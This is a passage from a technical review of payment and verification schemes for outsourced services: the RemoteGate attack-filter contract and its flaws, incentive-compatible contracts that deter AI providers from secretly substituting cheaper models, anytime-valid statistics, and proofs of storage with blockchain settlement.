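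If strong attacks occur unpredictably in one slot out of a hundred, and the client always notices a missing filter during them, q averages 1%. According to the table, the fee must then be at least 5.95c, even without false alarms. The client does nothing in quiet periods to improve its chances of noticing a missing filter. Aggarwal and colleagues write that it "will never query the gateway in the future" about a filter that is correctly in place. The client could send imitation attack packets from a computer behind the gateway, but only if it had access to such a computer and the provider did not recognise the packets as a test.

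A faster attack creates the opposite problem. If the attacker triples the rate, three times as many packets get through, even though the filter is just as accurate. The client can't see how many packets the filter stopped, so it may blame the provider.

Chance alone can also make an honest provider fail. Suppose the attacker sends one packet a second, ε is 1% and the slot lasts an hour. A filter exactly at the tolerance lets through 36 packets on average, one every 100 seconds. If they arrive at random, more than 36 get through about half the time, and the gaps are then too short to pass the test. The spoof check would correctly confirm that the packets came through the gateway, and the client would declare a breach.

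A little slack would solve this problem. If the client raised the alarm only above 50 packets, a filter exactly at the tolerance would fail the check about 1% of the time, while one that missed twice as many packets would fail more than 99% of the time. With no filter, 3,600 packets would arrive, so a client checking only whether a filter exists could set the limit in the hundreds. The packet count is a very good signal during a heavy, steady attack.

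The fee's guarantee is limited by the client's ability to recognise attacks. If 100,000 harmless packets an hour arrive through the gateway and the client mistakes 0.1% of them for attack packets, it will count 100 leaks an hour even though the filter was right to let those packets through.

Aggarwal and colleagues advise keeping ε below Δ/Γ, which avoids the need for slack by requiring a nearly perfect filter. At one attack packet a second over 30 days, the filter's error rate must be below one in 2.6 million packets. To confirm this with 95% confidence, the client would need about 7.8 million test packets without an error. Collecting them at one attack packet a second would take 90 days, three times as long as the service. The patent's examples of accuracy thresholds range from 60% to 99%, far below this standard.

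#### Blocking everybody

Aggarwal and colleagues also claim that the provider has no reason to install the wrong filter. However, a filter that drops everything addressed to the client would use very few resources, and the client would pay every installment because no attack packets would get through. The learning phase tests the filter on both good packets and attack packets, but during the service period the client counts only attack packets. The client might eventually notice that visitors from the gateway's network had disappeared, but the payment procedure doesn't check for this. The provider's own users might complain first. Aggarwal and colleagues do assume that a gateway wants to let through all the traffic its users want to send, which gives it some reason not to block everybody.

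#### Ignoring the client's checks

The provider can escape detection even more simply. If the gateway doesn't reply when the client traces the route again, the client concludes that the attack has moved elsewhere and pays the fee. If the gateway replies to the probes but ignores the spoof check, the client treats the source address as false and also pays. The provider can also take part in the spoof check but leave its stamp off the packets. Aggarwal and colleagues say in the patent that unstamped attack packets mean the source address is false, which clears the provider.

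A provider that removes the filter during the service period and ignores these checks can therefore collect the full fee, however heavy the attack. The spoof check works better before the contract, because a gateway that doesn't answer then loses the business. The client could treat a missing reply as a breach, but a severe flood may prevent an honest provider's replies from arriving, so the false-alarm rate would rise just when the client most needs the filter.

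### Bids, rewards and test labels

The earlier phases have weaknesses too. In the bidding, a provider can gain a lot by asking for more than its costs. Suppose each correct answer costs the provider 50 cents, and it thinks the client's limit is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and $2. An honest request for 50 cents brings no profit. The most profitable request is $1.25, which halves the chance of a deal from 75% to 37.5%.

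Aggarwal and colleagues support their claim that honest bidding is best with a theorem from Blumrosen and Dobzinski's *(Almost) Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (2016). In that theorem, the price is set at the median of the seller's possible values, without asking the seller. Dobzinski and Shaulker's *Welfare Maximization in Bilateral Trade* (2026) explains that if the payment depends on the value the seller reports, the seller can gain by misreporting it. Honest bidding can be a dominant strategy for both sides only if the price is independent of both bids. If the seller names the price, honest bidding is a dominant strategy only for the buyer.

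Aggarwal and colleagues also claim that their rule achieves at least half of the optimal welfare, which is the value that would result if the item always went to whoever valued it more. Dobzinski and Shaulker note that no fixed share of the optimal welfare is guaranteed when the seller names the price. In a footnote, Aggarwal and colleagues say the theorem holds for any distribution of values, including one with a single possible value. With a single possible value, though, the provider's value would be known beforehand and no bid would be needed. Aggarwal and colleagues also say they don't assume any shared knowledge of the distributions.

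An inflated learning rate does harm mainly by preventing some worthwhile deals. It doesn't give the provider a reason to drop the filter later. A high service fee even helps, because it gives the provider more to lose.

The timing problem in the pseudocode for later rounds could be more serious. The earlier example had 80 correct answers in the first round and 95 in the second. If both parties enter zero for the second round because they don't know its result yet, the rate is 50 cents instead of 23, and the reward is $87.50 instead of $40. That is more than the $80 for finishing in one round, so Lemma 1 fails and a provider can profit from prolonging the learning. In the patent, the client calculates the reward after each test, though with a different formula.

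The learning phase also reveals more than the RemoteGate paper states in its list of contributions, which is that the client learns only the filter's accuracy on the test packets. The provider returns a label for every packet, and 100 labels can contain up to 100 bits of information, whereas an accuracy score on 100 packets has 101 possible values and so contains less than 7 bits. The client also chooses the packets. If the filter treated port numbers above some cut-off differently, the client could find the exact cut-off among all 65,536 possible values with two rounds of 256 test packets.

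This could expose more than the new filter, because the provider starts from its existing security policy. Aggarwal and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that the client learns whatever it can infer from the labels. The provider couldn't send only a score, because it would then be evaluating itself.

### What an arbiter could decide from two logs

Aggarwal and colleagues consider the details of the third party's work unimportant for their algorithm. This may be fair for disputes about money or test scores, because payment records, the commitments and a rerun of the learning phase could settle them.

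It is much harder to establish whether the filter was running. The provider could remove it and let 3,600 attack packets reach the client in an hour, or the filter could work perfectly while a client who wants its money back writes 3,600 invented packets into its log. The client's log can be identical in both cases, down to the word "BREACH". The provider's log doesn't help, because during the service period the provider's algorithm only checks whether the fee has arrived. An arbiter with no other evidence would have to rule the same way in both cases, so either the cheating provider or the cheating client would win.

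Tossing a coin would deter the provider in the one-day example, since a refund in one case in six is enough. But it would also give a dishonest client an average of 23c for a false claim in the last hour.

The stamp from the spoof check marks packets that came through the gateway, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence, because the provider sends the stamp to the client, who could add it to invented packets. In the patent, Aggarwal and colleagues allow the provider to use a digital signature instead, which the client couldn't forge. The provider would then have to sign the packets that proved its own breach, and it could refuse. The arbiter could count the refusal against the provider, but would first have to rule out that the messages were lost in the flood.

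Traffic records from a network operator between the two parties would be more useful, if the operator kept them and both parties trusted it. Without such records, the client can also exploit the end of the agreement. It needs nothing more from the provider after the last slot, so it can refuse to pay the final fee and risk only a dispute that the arbiter may be unable to resolve.

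## Contracts that stay sound when the client can leave at any time

The RemoteGate parties agree in advance how long the service will last, but buyers of AI services rarely do. They pay per request or through a subscription that renews automatically, and they leave when they like, often in response to the last few answers. In *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*, Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026) looked for a payment rule that keeps the provider honest no matter when the client leaves.

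Under such a contract, the client scores the answers and ties payment to the scores so that the agreed model earns the provider at least as much as a cheaper one would. Economists call this kind of payment rule incentive-compatible. It does not show the client which model is running.

### Routing policies, quality signals and stopping rules

The provider owns several models and a router, the software that picks a model for each request. The router follows a routing policy, which may be partly random and may depend on how earlier answers turned out. The provider chooses between the agreed policy and a cheap policy, and the client can't see the choice. In the simplest case, the agreed policy sends every request to the agreed model, and the cheap policy sends every request to a cheaper one.

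After each step, the client receives a quality signal, a score based on the request and the answer. A step may be a single task or a month of requests. The simplest signal is pass or fail, such as whether a repaired program passes its tests.

A stopping rule, such as "after twelve months" or "after the third bad answer", determines when the client leaves, given the signals so far. Clients usually keep their rule private, so the contract has to work for any rule. The client pays a single sum when it leaves. Velasevic and colleagues chose this for simplicity and note that discounts and refunds could turn it into monthly or per-use payments.

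The main numerical example uses two older Claude models on a set of software repairs. The agreed model, Claude Opus 4.1, solves 61% of the tasks at a cost of $27.03 each. The cheaper model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solves 50% at a cost of $8.05 each.

### Three payment rules that fail

The table shows the provider's expected profit under three familiar payment rules and, for each, a stopping rule that defeats it. F is the fee.

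| Payment rule | When the client leaves | Profit with the agreed model | Profit with the cheaper model |
|---|---|---|---|
| F per task | After 10 tasks | 10F − $270.30 | 10F − $80.50 |
| F per success | At the first success | F − $44.31 | F − $16.10 |
| F for a perfect record | At the first failure | −$69.31 | −$16.10 |

A fee per task is the same for both models, so the provider keeps whatever it saves on computing.

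Paying per success can still make it profitable to substitute a cheaper model if the client needs only one success, such as the proof of a difficult theorem, and leaves as soon as it has one. The provider then collects one fee whichever model it runs, so raising the fee doesn't help. The agreed model needs 1/0.61 attempts on average and the cheaper one 1/0.50, which gives the costs in the table. The cheaper model is more profitable whenever the ratio of costs per attempt (here 3.36) is greater than the ratio of success rates (here 1.22).

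Under the perfect-record rule, the client pays one large sum if every task succeeds and nothing otherwise. The rule comes from contracts of known length, where it can minimize the client's expected payment. If the client leaves at the first failure, the record always contains a failure, so the client never pays and the provider loses less money by running the cheaper model.

A deadline doesn't solve the problem. Velasevic and colleagues give an example with at most two tasks, in which the agreed model costs $1 per task and succeeds three times out of four, while the substitute costs nothing and succeeds once in four. The client pays $2 if it runs one task and that task succeeds, $4 if it runs two and both succeed, and nothing if any task fails. These payments keep the provider honest if the client always leaves after one task, or always after two. But if the client leaves after a success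 on the first task and tries again after a failure, an honest provider earns 25 cents on average and a dishonest one earns 50 cents.

### A fixed sum and a likelihood ratio

The paper's Theorem 1 describes the best contract, meaning the one with the smallest budget, where the budget is the most the client could ever have to pay. The client compares two explanations of the signals it has seen. The likelihood ratio M is the probability of getting exactly those signals from the cheap policy, divided by the probability of getting them from the agreed policy. On leaving, the client pays

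w = B* if M ≤ 1, and w = 0 if M > 1.

In the coding example, each success multiplies M by 0.50/0.61, or 0.82, and each failure multiplies it by 0.50/0.39, or 1.28. M is at most 1 when at least about 55.5% of the tasks have succeeded, so the client pays if the record looks more like the agreed model's than the cheaper one's.

The size of the payment is

B* = the largest value, over all stopping rules τ, of (C(τ) − C′(τ)) / d(τ).

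C(τ) and C′(τ) are the provider's expected total costs under the agreed policy and the cheap one by the time the client leaves, so the numerator is the saving from cheating. The denominator, d(τ), is the total variation distance between the distributions of the signals under the two policies. This is the most that the probability of any event the client could observe differs between the policies. It is 0 if the signals can't help the client tell the policies apart and 1 if they always reveal which policy the provider is following.

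The proof starts from the fact that, to keep the provider honest, the expected payment under the agreed policy must exceed that under the cheap one by at least the saving. Promising a dollar for a particular series of signals widens this gap if the agreed policy is more likely to produce the series, and narrows it if the cheap policy is. A client with a budget of B therefore gets the widest gap by paying B whenever M ≤ 1 and nothing otherwise. The gap is then B × d(τ), so the budget must be at least the saving divided by d(τ). The condition M ≤ 1 is the same for every stopping rule, so a single contract can be the best for all of them.

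If the contract covers only one task, the formula gives

B* = (27.03 − 8.05) / (0.61 − 0.50) = 18.98 / 0.11 ≈ 172.5.

The client pays about $172.55 for a success and nothing for a failure. On average, an honest provider receives $105.25 and a dishonest one receives $86.27, but both keep $78.22 after costs, so a provider gains nothing by cheating. The client pays an average of $105 for work that costs $27 because a single pass or fail is such weak evidence of which model did the work.

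The $172.5 figure is also uncertain. According to the leaderboard page *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, the 61% is the average of two runs of 50 tasks each. *Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025)*, the leaderboard's page on that model, lists one run, which solved 54% for $1,789.67, so the other must have solved 68% for about $913. The budget would be about $693 based on the worse run and $57 based on the better one. The costs are also list prices without caching discounts, and a provider that runs the models itself would have different costs.

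Longer contracts are cheaper per task because the evidence accumulates. If the client is certain to stay for 25 tasks, d is about 0.42 and the budget is about $1,130, or $45 per task. An honest provider receives about $35 per task on average. A client that may leave earlier has to promise at least as much as one that is certain to stay, and it would owe the full $1,130 even if it left after a single successful task.

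### The link to hypothesis tests

In *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024) studied a client that pays for a language model's answer according to the answer's score. They proved that the contract with the smallest budget pays a fixed amount if a hypothesis test attributes the answer to the agreed model, and nothing otherwise. The test can wrongly accept the cheaper model or reject the agreed one. If R is the sum of these two error probabilities for the best test, and b is the provider's saving from cheating, the budget is b/(1 − R).

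In the coding example, a client that pays only for successes accepts the cheaper model half the time and rejects the agreed one 39% of the time. These error rates add up to R = 0.89, so 1 − R is 0.11, which is the total variation distance given earlier.

A client that doesn't know the provider's costs can set b to an upper limit on the saving. When Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen tried this with the open CodeLlama models on two sets of programming problems, the uncertainty raised the payments by about 15%. The easier set needed the more expensive contract, because the models' success rates on it were closer together. For conversations that GPT-4 graded from 1 to 10, they looked for the contract with the smallest budget among those that never pay less for a better grade. That contract paid nothing for the worst grade, a basic amount for most others and a bonus for the best.

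*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) considers a provider that secretly chooses both the model and the number of tokens it spends on reasoning. The client pays the provider a fixed share of the result's value. In the paper's standard case, the provider uses the cheaper model if this share is below a threshold and the better model if it is above. If the better model's extra quality is too small for its cost, no share is high enough. This contract is easier to explain than one based on a likelihood ratio, but a client that sets the share even slightly too low gets the cheaper model every time.

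### An honest provider may still lose money

Theorem 1 compares honesty with cheating, but it compares neither with turning the contract down. In another pair of models from the paper, the agreed one solves 72% of tasks at $9.28 each and the cheaper one solves 54% at $7.78. The budget per task is $1.50/0.18, or $8.33, which is less than the agreed model costs. The provider would lose an average of $3.28 per task with either model, so it would refuse to sign. The client could solve this by adding a flat $7.78 per task and calculating the contract from the remaining costs of $1.50 and zero. Running the cheaper model would then never lose money, and honesty would pay at least as well.

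The client can also abuse its freedom to leave. In the coding example, M rises above 1 as soon as either of the first two tasks fails, and a client that leaves at that moment owes nothing. Even an honest provider fails at least one of those two tasks 63% of the time.

Partial substitution is also a problem, because the theorem covers only two policies. When the client that is certain to stay for 25 tasks promises $1,130, a provider that sends a random 10% of the tasks to the cheaper model saves about $47 but loses only about $41 in expected payment. The client would have to raise the budget to about $1,345 to make such small substitutions unprofitable. The one-task contract doesn't have this weakness, because both the saving and the loss are proportional to the substitution rate.

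### Looking at the signals again and again

A client that leaves once the record looks bad enough is like a researcher who tests the data after every new observation and stops at the first striking result. Repeated testing increases the chance of a false alarm, which was 46% for the twelve independent monthly checks mentioned earlier. Testing all the data gathered so far, instead of only the latest month's, makes the results overlap but doesn't remove the problem. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) reports a simulation in which an ordinary 5% test, applied 100 times to a growing set of data with no real effect, raised a false alarm in 37.6% of the runs. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) explains that a false alarm is usually certain if the testing never stops.

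A client who can leave at any time needs a measure of evidence that remains valid however often they look at it. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) explains such a measure as a bet. A sceptic starts with one dollar and bets repeatedly against the claim that the provider is honest. The odds are fair if the claim is true, and the sceptic can't bet more than they have. If the provider is honest, no betting strategy or stopping rule can raise the sceptic's expected wealth above one dollar. A running total with this property is called an e-process.

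The likelihood ratio M is an e-process. If the provider is honest, the next task multiplies it on average by

0.61 × (0.50/0.61) + 0.39 × (0.50/0.39) = 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.

If the provider is using the cheap policy, M tends to grow, and no other bet has a higher expected growth rate. The French mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 how unlikely a large value is when the claim is true. For an honest provider,

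P(M ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

If the client raises the alarm when M reaches 20, the chance of a false alarm over the whole contract is therefore at most 5%. In the coding example, M would take roughly 120 tasks on average to reach 20 if the cheaper model did all the work.

Checking the data repeatedly can even shorten a test. Ramdas and Wang compare two ways to distinguish a coin that lands heads 50% of the time from one that lands heads 60% of the time, with a 5% chance of each kind of error. A fixed-size test needs 280 tosses, while a test that checks the likelihood ratio after every toss and stops when the ratio is high or low enough needs about 139 on average. *Who Drifted* (2026) compared methods for monitoring the scores that language models give to other models' answers. On two datasets in which nothing had changed, a conventional rolling test raised a false alarm in 75% and 67% of the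 runs, and an e-process did so in about 3%.

Velasevic and colleagues use Ville's inequality to protect the provider. If the client pays whenever M ≤ 1/α, an honest provider goes unpaid with probability at most α, whatever stopping rule the client uses. Theorem 1's contract corresponds to α = 1, so this bound gives the provider no protection there.

But a small α conflicts with the freedom to leave early. With α = 5%, the client may withhold the money only once M rises above 20, which takes at least 13 failures in the coding example. A client that leaves within twelve tasks therefore always pays, and a provider that expects this might as well use the cheaper model, however large the budget is. If the client may leave after a single task, one failure has to be enough to lose the payment, so α must be above 0.78. An honest provider then has a 39% chance of earning nothing from a client that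 leaves after the first task. Scoring the tasks in larger batches would allow a lower α, but the client would have to stay until the end of each batch.

### Betting without knowing the models

To calculate M, the client has to know how often each model succeeds. A client without this knowledge can ask the provider to promise an average score, s₀, and bet against the promise. It starts with E = 1. Before each new score s, it chooses a stake λ and afterwards multiplies E by

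1 + λ(s₀ − s).

Scores below the promised level increase E, and scores above it reduce E. The client may vary the stake from step to step, but must choose each stake before seeing that step's score and keep it small enough that E can't become negative. If the provider's expected score is at least s₀ at every step, Ville's inequality applies to E, so paying whenever E ≤ 1/α gives the provider the same protection as before.

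With a promised success rate of 61% and a stake of 0.46, a success multiplies E by 0.82 and a failure by 1.28. These are the factors of the likelihood ratio, so the client gets the best contract without calculating M. A client that doesn't know the cheaper model's success rate can't work out this stake, but Velasevic and colleagues found that stakes close to it raised the necessary budget only a little.

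The betting method determines only when the client should pay. To calculate how much, the client still needs both models' success rates and costs.

### Experiments with leaderboard data

The number of possible stopping rules grows rapidly with the length of the contract. With pass or fail signals, there are 4 for a contract of at most two tasks, 676 for four and 458,329 for five. Velasevic and colleagues calculate the budget without listing them all, by working backwards from the last task. For a proposed budget, their program calculates at each point whether the client leaving or staying would make cheating more attractive. If cheating is profitable under the worst stopping rule, the program tries a larger budget. Only the numbers of successes and failures matter, not their order, so a personal computer can do the calculation for hundreds of tasks.

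The researchers took success rates and costs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking of AI agents, and considered contracts of up to 25, 50, 100 and 200 tasks. They compared each budget with the one that would be enough if everybody knew when the client would leave. The extra cost of not knowing was higher for longer contracts, which allow more stopping rules, and for lower values of α.

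They also designed a contract to deter one substitute for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that it deterred every other Claude model on the leaderboard. This isn't guaranteed, because in an artificial example they found that a contract may fail to deter a policy that is both less accurate and more expensive than the one it was designed against.

These results are all calculations, and no provider or client took part. They also assume that every task is equally difficult, but a provider that can recognise easy tasks could send only those to the cheaper model and lose fewer successes than expected from the averages.

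The contract also needs scores that both parties accept. In the 25-task example, a client could save $1,130 by marking a few successes as failures. Software tests that both sides can run would prevent this, but a client's opinion of a summary would not.

Velasevic and colleagues assume that the client is powerful enough, alone or with other clients, to propose its own payment terms. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) warns that if a few providers come to dominate the market, only clients with market power will be able to negotiate payment by results. An ordinary subscriber will then have to accept the provider's price list.

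### When scoring the answers costs money

A careful evaluation may need a human expert or a long series of tests, a cost that the discussion so far has ignored. In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) let the client start with a rough, cheap evaluation and then decide whether to pay for a better one.

In one experiment, the rough signal was whether an answer was longer than 250 characters, and the better one was a human comparison with a reference answer. Under the best contract, the client paid 3 cents for each long answer without further checks. A person compared each short answer with the reference, and the client paid 47 cents if it was better. This gave the client a net benefit of $1.00 per answer, 14% more than the best contract without the choice of when to inspect, assuming a winning answer is worth $2. In a second experiment, on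 coding tasks, the best use of extra tests depended on their price. When they were cheap, the client ran them after a perfect result in the first tests. At higher prices, it ran them only after a complete failure, and at still higher prices it didn't run them at all.

Inspection can also use up everything the parties would gain from the deal. In an example from the paper, a good model costs the provider $1 per answer and gives the client $2 of value, while a bad model costs nothing and is worthless. The rough signal carries no information, but for $1 the client can find out for certain which model produced the answer. The two sides would have $1 to share if they trusted each other, but without trust the client has to spend $1 on inspection and pay the provider $1, which leaves it with no net gain.

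Random inspection lowers the cost of checking. The client could promise to inspect one answer in ten and pay $10 for each good answer it finds. The provider would still receive $1 per answer on average, but inspection would cost only 10 cents per answer, so the client would keep 90 cents. Inspecting one answer in a hundred and paying $100 would leave it with 99 cents. Saig, Garbuz and colleagues prove that no best contract exists, because the client can always do better by inspecting less often and promising more. Long before the inspection rate approached zero, the promised payment would exceed the client's budget, and a cautious provider would refuse to work for a tiny chance of a very large payment.

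They restore a best contract by limiting what the client may promise. One option is to stop the client from committing to an inspection rate in advance, so that it inspects only when doing so leaves it no worse off. Another is to let inspection reduce the payment but never increase it. Random inspection still saves money in some cases under these limits, but not in the example above under the second limit. If the client inspects a share x of the answers there, it has to pay 1/x dollars for every good or uninspected answer to keep the provider honest. Including inspections, each answer costs 1/x + x dollars, which is never less than the $2 it is worth.

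## Paying by the period for storage that can be proved

Checking that a provider still has a client's file can take little effort. The client pays a monthly fee, the provider proves every month that it still has the file, and neither wants outsiders to learn the details. RemoteGate has almost the same arrangement for an attack filter. But a provider that has lost a file can no longer answer questions about its contents, whereas a provider without the filter may look no different when there are no attacks.

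Storage providers have reasons to cheat. Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, in *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, mention that a provider might discard files nobody opens so that it can sell the space again, or hide an accidental data loss to protect its reputation. The client might not notice for years, and downloading a whole archive every month to check it would be slow and expensive.

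### How a proof of retrievability works

A proof of retrievability is a short proof that a file is intact and that the client could recover all of it, according to Bowers, Juels and Oprea, in *Proofs of Retrievability*. The version by Shacham and Waters, in *Compact Proofs of Retrievability*, needs only simple arithmetic. The client cuts the file into blocks and treats each block as a number mᵢ. It chooses a secret number α and a secret key that produces a random-looking number rᵢ for each position in the file. It then gives every block a tag,

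σᵢ = rᵢ + α × mᵢ,

and uploads the blocks with their tags. After that it can delete its own copy and keep only α and the key.

To check the file, the client names some randomly chosen blocks and a random coefficient vᵢ for each. The provider multiplies each block by its coefficient and adds up the results to get μ. It does the same with the tags to get σ, and sends back the two totals. The client accepts them if

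σ = α × μ + the sum of all vᵢ × rᵢ.

Suppose the file has two blocks, 4 and 7, and the client's secrets are α = 3, r₁ = 5 and r₂ = 2. The tags are 17 and 23. For the coefficients 2 and 1, the provider returns μ = 15 and σ = 57, and the client calculates 3 × 15 + 2 × 5 + 1 × 2 = 57. A provider that has lost the second block can't work out μ, and without α it can't make up another μ and σ that match. The real scheme uses much larger numbers, but the answer can be as short as 20 bytes however long the file is. Without the coefficients, the provider would prove only that it knows the sum of the sampled blocks.

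Ateniese and colleagues give the classic example of how many blocks to sample. If a provider has lost 1% of a 10,000-block file, a challenge on 460 random blocks will reveal the loss more than 99% of the time. The spot-check formula gives a probability of 1 − 0.99⁴⁶⁰, or 99.02%.

The same check would find a single missing block only 4.6% of the time, and one missing block can make a compressed or encrypted file useless. Before uploading, the client therefore adds redundancy with an erasure code, so that it can rebuild the file from only some of the blocks. If any half of the blocks is enough, the file doubles in size, but the provider has to lose more than half of the blocks to destroy it. A check of 80 random blocks would miss a loss that large with a probability of less than 1 in 2⁸⁰. Smaller losses may go unnoticed, but the client can repair them.

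Shacham and Waters prove that this works against any provider, however it organises its storage. They describe an algorithm, the extractor, that could reassemble the file by repeatedly challenging the provider's software, even if the software answered only a small share of the challenges correctly. A provider that can pass the check must therefore have access to the whole file in some form.

### A client that avoids paying

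The proof still has to be exchanged for money. *Zero-Knowledge Contingent Payments Revisited* (Campanelli, Gennaro and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem using an imaginary storage company, FileBox. The client wants to see the proof before paying, and FileBox wants to be paid before sending the proof. A seller of an ordinary digital item can send it encrypted, prove that the encrypted item is the right one, and then sell the key. This fails for a storage proof, because a client convinced that FileBox holds a valid proof already knows that the file is safe and has no reason to buy the key.

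In this solution, the provider sends the client a scrambled number, which the provider can use to collect the fee only if it has a valid storage proof. The client can't tell whether the provider has one, so it puts the fee on a blockchain, a public ledger that nobody can alter afterwards. If the provider collects the fee, the client knows that the file is still stored.

In *Recurring Contingent Service Payment* (2022), Abadi, Murdoch and Zacharias found that a client could cheat an honest provider under both protocols that Campanelli and colleagues had built this way. The client attaches a wrong tag to one block and later includes that block in a challenge. In the example above, it might calculate the second tag as if the block were 8, which gives 26 instead of 23. The honest provider then returns σ = 60, the check fails, and the client keeps its money although the provider has stored the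 file intact. Abadi and colleagues call this a free-riding attack. The provider can't tell whether the client cheated or its own disk failed.

The attack is possible because the storage proofs were designed for an honest client, but the payment protocols that use them are meant to work even if either side is dishonest. The client doesn't have to show that its tags are correct. Georg Fuchsbauer's *WI Is Not Enough* describes a separate flaw that could let a client obtain the storage proof without paying.

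### The harm in a public record

The free rider can also use the blockchain to choose a victim. Anyone can see which providers have collected their fees, so a few months of records show which of them store files reliably. The free rider wants a reliable provider because it still needs its file.

The payments alone would reveal the results even if the proofs were encrypted. Abadi and colleagues worry that news of a failed proof could lower a company's share price or help fraudsters. They cite British scam texts, supposedly from the Post Office, that asked for a redelivery fee. In one survey, 61% of people had received such a message. A fraudster who knew that a storage company had just failed a proof could write to its customers about a fault that really happened. An outsider could also estimate how much data the client has stored by comparing the size of the deposit with the provider's price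 list.

### The 2022 protocol

Abadi and colleagues replace the secret tags with a Merkle tree, which the provider can check. The client applies a hash function, which turns data into a short fingerprint, to each pair of blocks, then to each pair of fingerprints, until only one fingerprint, the root, is left. The provider builds the same tree from the file it receives and refuses the job if its root differs from the client's. To prove later that it has a particular block, the provider sends the block and the neighbouring fingerprints on the way up to the root. A file of 2²⁸ blocks requires 28 of these fingerprints.

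Before the service starts, both parties put a deposit into a smart contract. The client deposits enough to pay for every billing period and for an arbiter in each one. The provider deposits only enough to cover possible arbiter fees. To hide the real price, both base their deposits on the most expensive entries in the provider's price list. They also publish matching commitments to the real prices and to an encryption key, so neither can later claim to have agreed to something else.

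At the end of each period, the client posts an encrypted random key, which the provider uses to work out which 460 blocks it has to prove it stores. The provider posts the encrypted proofs, padded to a standard length, and the client checks them on its own computer. If the client's challenge is invalid, the provider records this and posts meaningless data of the same length, so outsiders notice nothing. A client that stops sending challenges still has to pay.

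No money moves and neither party complains until the end of an agreed private period, which normally covers the whole contract. Either party can then send its complaints and the encryption key to the arbiter. The arbiter decrypts the disputed messages, checks the challenge and then the proof, and reports to the smart contract how often each side broke the rules. Since one wrong block is enough to prove that the provider broke the rules, the arbiter only has to check one path through the tree instead of 460.

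Suppose a contract runs for twelve months at $10 a month, with an arbiter's fee of $1 per complaint, and the highest prices on the list are $50 and $2. The client deposits $624 and the provider $24. The table shows how the smart contract divides the money.

| What happened | Client | Provider | Arbiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both were honest | $504 | $144 | $0 |
| The provider failed two proofs | $524 | $122 | $2 |
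| The client made one false complaint | $503 | $144 | $1 |

This arbiter works from a single record to which both sides contributed, whereas RemoteGate's had two private logs that either side could have invented. Its work is pure calculation, so the smart contract can do it without a third party. Large proofs would be expensive to post, so the provider can send them directly to the client and ask for a signed receipt. If the receipt doesn't come, the provider gives the proof to the arbiter, which passes it on to the client, so neither side can gain by claiming that a message was lost.

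Any fee that covers the full cost of storage makes deletion unprofitable, even in the last month. A provider that deletes a share x of the blocks saves roughly a share x of its costs, but fails the check with probability 1 − (1 − x)⁴⁶⁰, which is never less than x. In the earlier RemoteGate example, by contrast, the last slot required a fee of ten times the running cost.

But privacy requires an honest provider to wait until the end of the contract for its money, and the client to lock up several times what it will eventually pay. In the example, the client locks up $624 for a service that costs $120.

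### What the theorem guarantees

Abadi and colleagues define security separately for each party that might cheat. A dishonest provider must not be able to get an invalid proof past the client or the arbiter, or change the amounts they receive. A dishonest client must not be able to make the provider accept a false root or an invalid challenge, or avoid paying for a valid proof. Outsiders must not learn what is in the file. Until the private period ends, they also must not be able to guess whether a proof was valid more accurately than the general failure rate allows.

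The main theorem is that the protocol meets this definition except with negligible probability, one that falls faster than any power of 1/λ as the key length λ grows. This holds if the hash tree, the encryption, the signatures, the commitments and the generator of random-looking numbers are all secure, the blockchain is tamper-proof, and the arbiter is honest. The theorem doesn't assume that either party cares about profit, so it also covers a malicious provider.

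However, the guarantee covers only the client's fees. A malicious provider can still delete the file, and a client who loses years of accounts gets back only the fees for the months in which the proofs failed.

### Measured costs

The researchers tested the protocol on files of up to 4 GB, cut into blocks of only 16 bytes.

| Step | 64 MB file | 4 GB file |
|---|---|---|
| Client prepares the file | 23 seconds | 27 minutes |
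| Provider checks the preparation | 9 seconds | 9 minutes |
| Provider makes one proof | 22 seconds | 30 minutes |
| Client checks one proof | 0.09 seconds | 0.24 seconds |
| Arbiter settles one complaint | 0.02 milliseconds | 0.1 milliseconds |

According to the paper's summary, checking a proof for a 4 GB file takes 90 milliseconds, but the detailed results give that time for the 64 MB file. Either way, the client's monthly work is trivial. The provider needs half an hour per proof because it rebuilds the tree every time. It could store the tree instead, but with such small blocks the tree takes up as much space as the file. Each proof is also about 200 kilobytes, ten thousand times as long as the shortest answer in Shacham and Waters's scheme.

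Blockchain fees for a year of monthly checks with no disputes come to about $5.85 at the exchange rate the researchers used. That may be more than the storage costs. *Rationally Analyzing Shelby* (Crystal, Goren and Kominers, 2025) puts the monthly payment for storage at around $30 per terabyte, or $1.44 a year for 4 GB.

### When the checkers are paid too

Shelby, the storage network that Crystal and colleagues studied, reduces blockchain costs by having the storage providers check each other. But a checker earns a small reward for each successful check it reports. If nobody verifies the reports, the model has only one equilibrium in which no provider randomises, and in it all the providers store nothing, check nothing, and collect rewards for reporting success.

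Shelby addresses this by requiring the underlying proof for about one in 5,000 reported successes and fining a checker that can't produce it. A false report earns $0.0000005 but, with a $1,000 fine, costs 20 cents on average. This is random inspection again, but with a large fine instead of a large bonus, so it is limited by how much the checkers can deposit.

A lazy checker can still report success without checking, then ask the provider for the proof only if an inspector picks that report. Crystal and colleagues therefore suggest that each checker submit a commitment to all the proofs it has received before anyone knows which reports the inspector will pick. A proof obtained afterwards would not match the commitment. They show that, with this change, no group of fewer than half of the providers can make all its members better off by cheating together.

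### From storing a model to running it

A model's weights are a file, so a provider can prove in the same way that it has them. A model with 405 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 810 GB. Storing it costs about $4 a month at Crystal and colleagues' estimate of $5 per terabyte. A provider that answers every request with a cheaper model can easily afford to keep the agreed one on a disk and pass every storage check.

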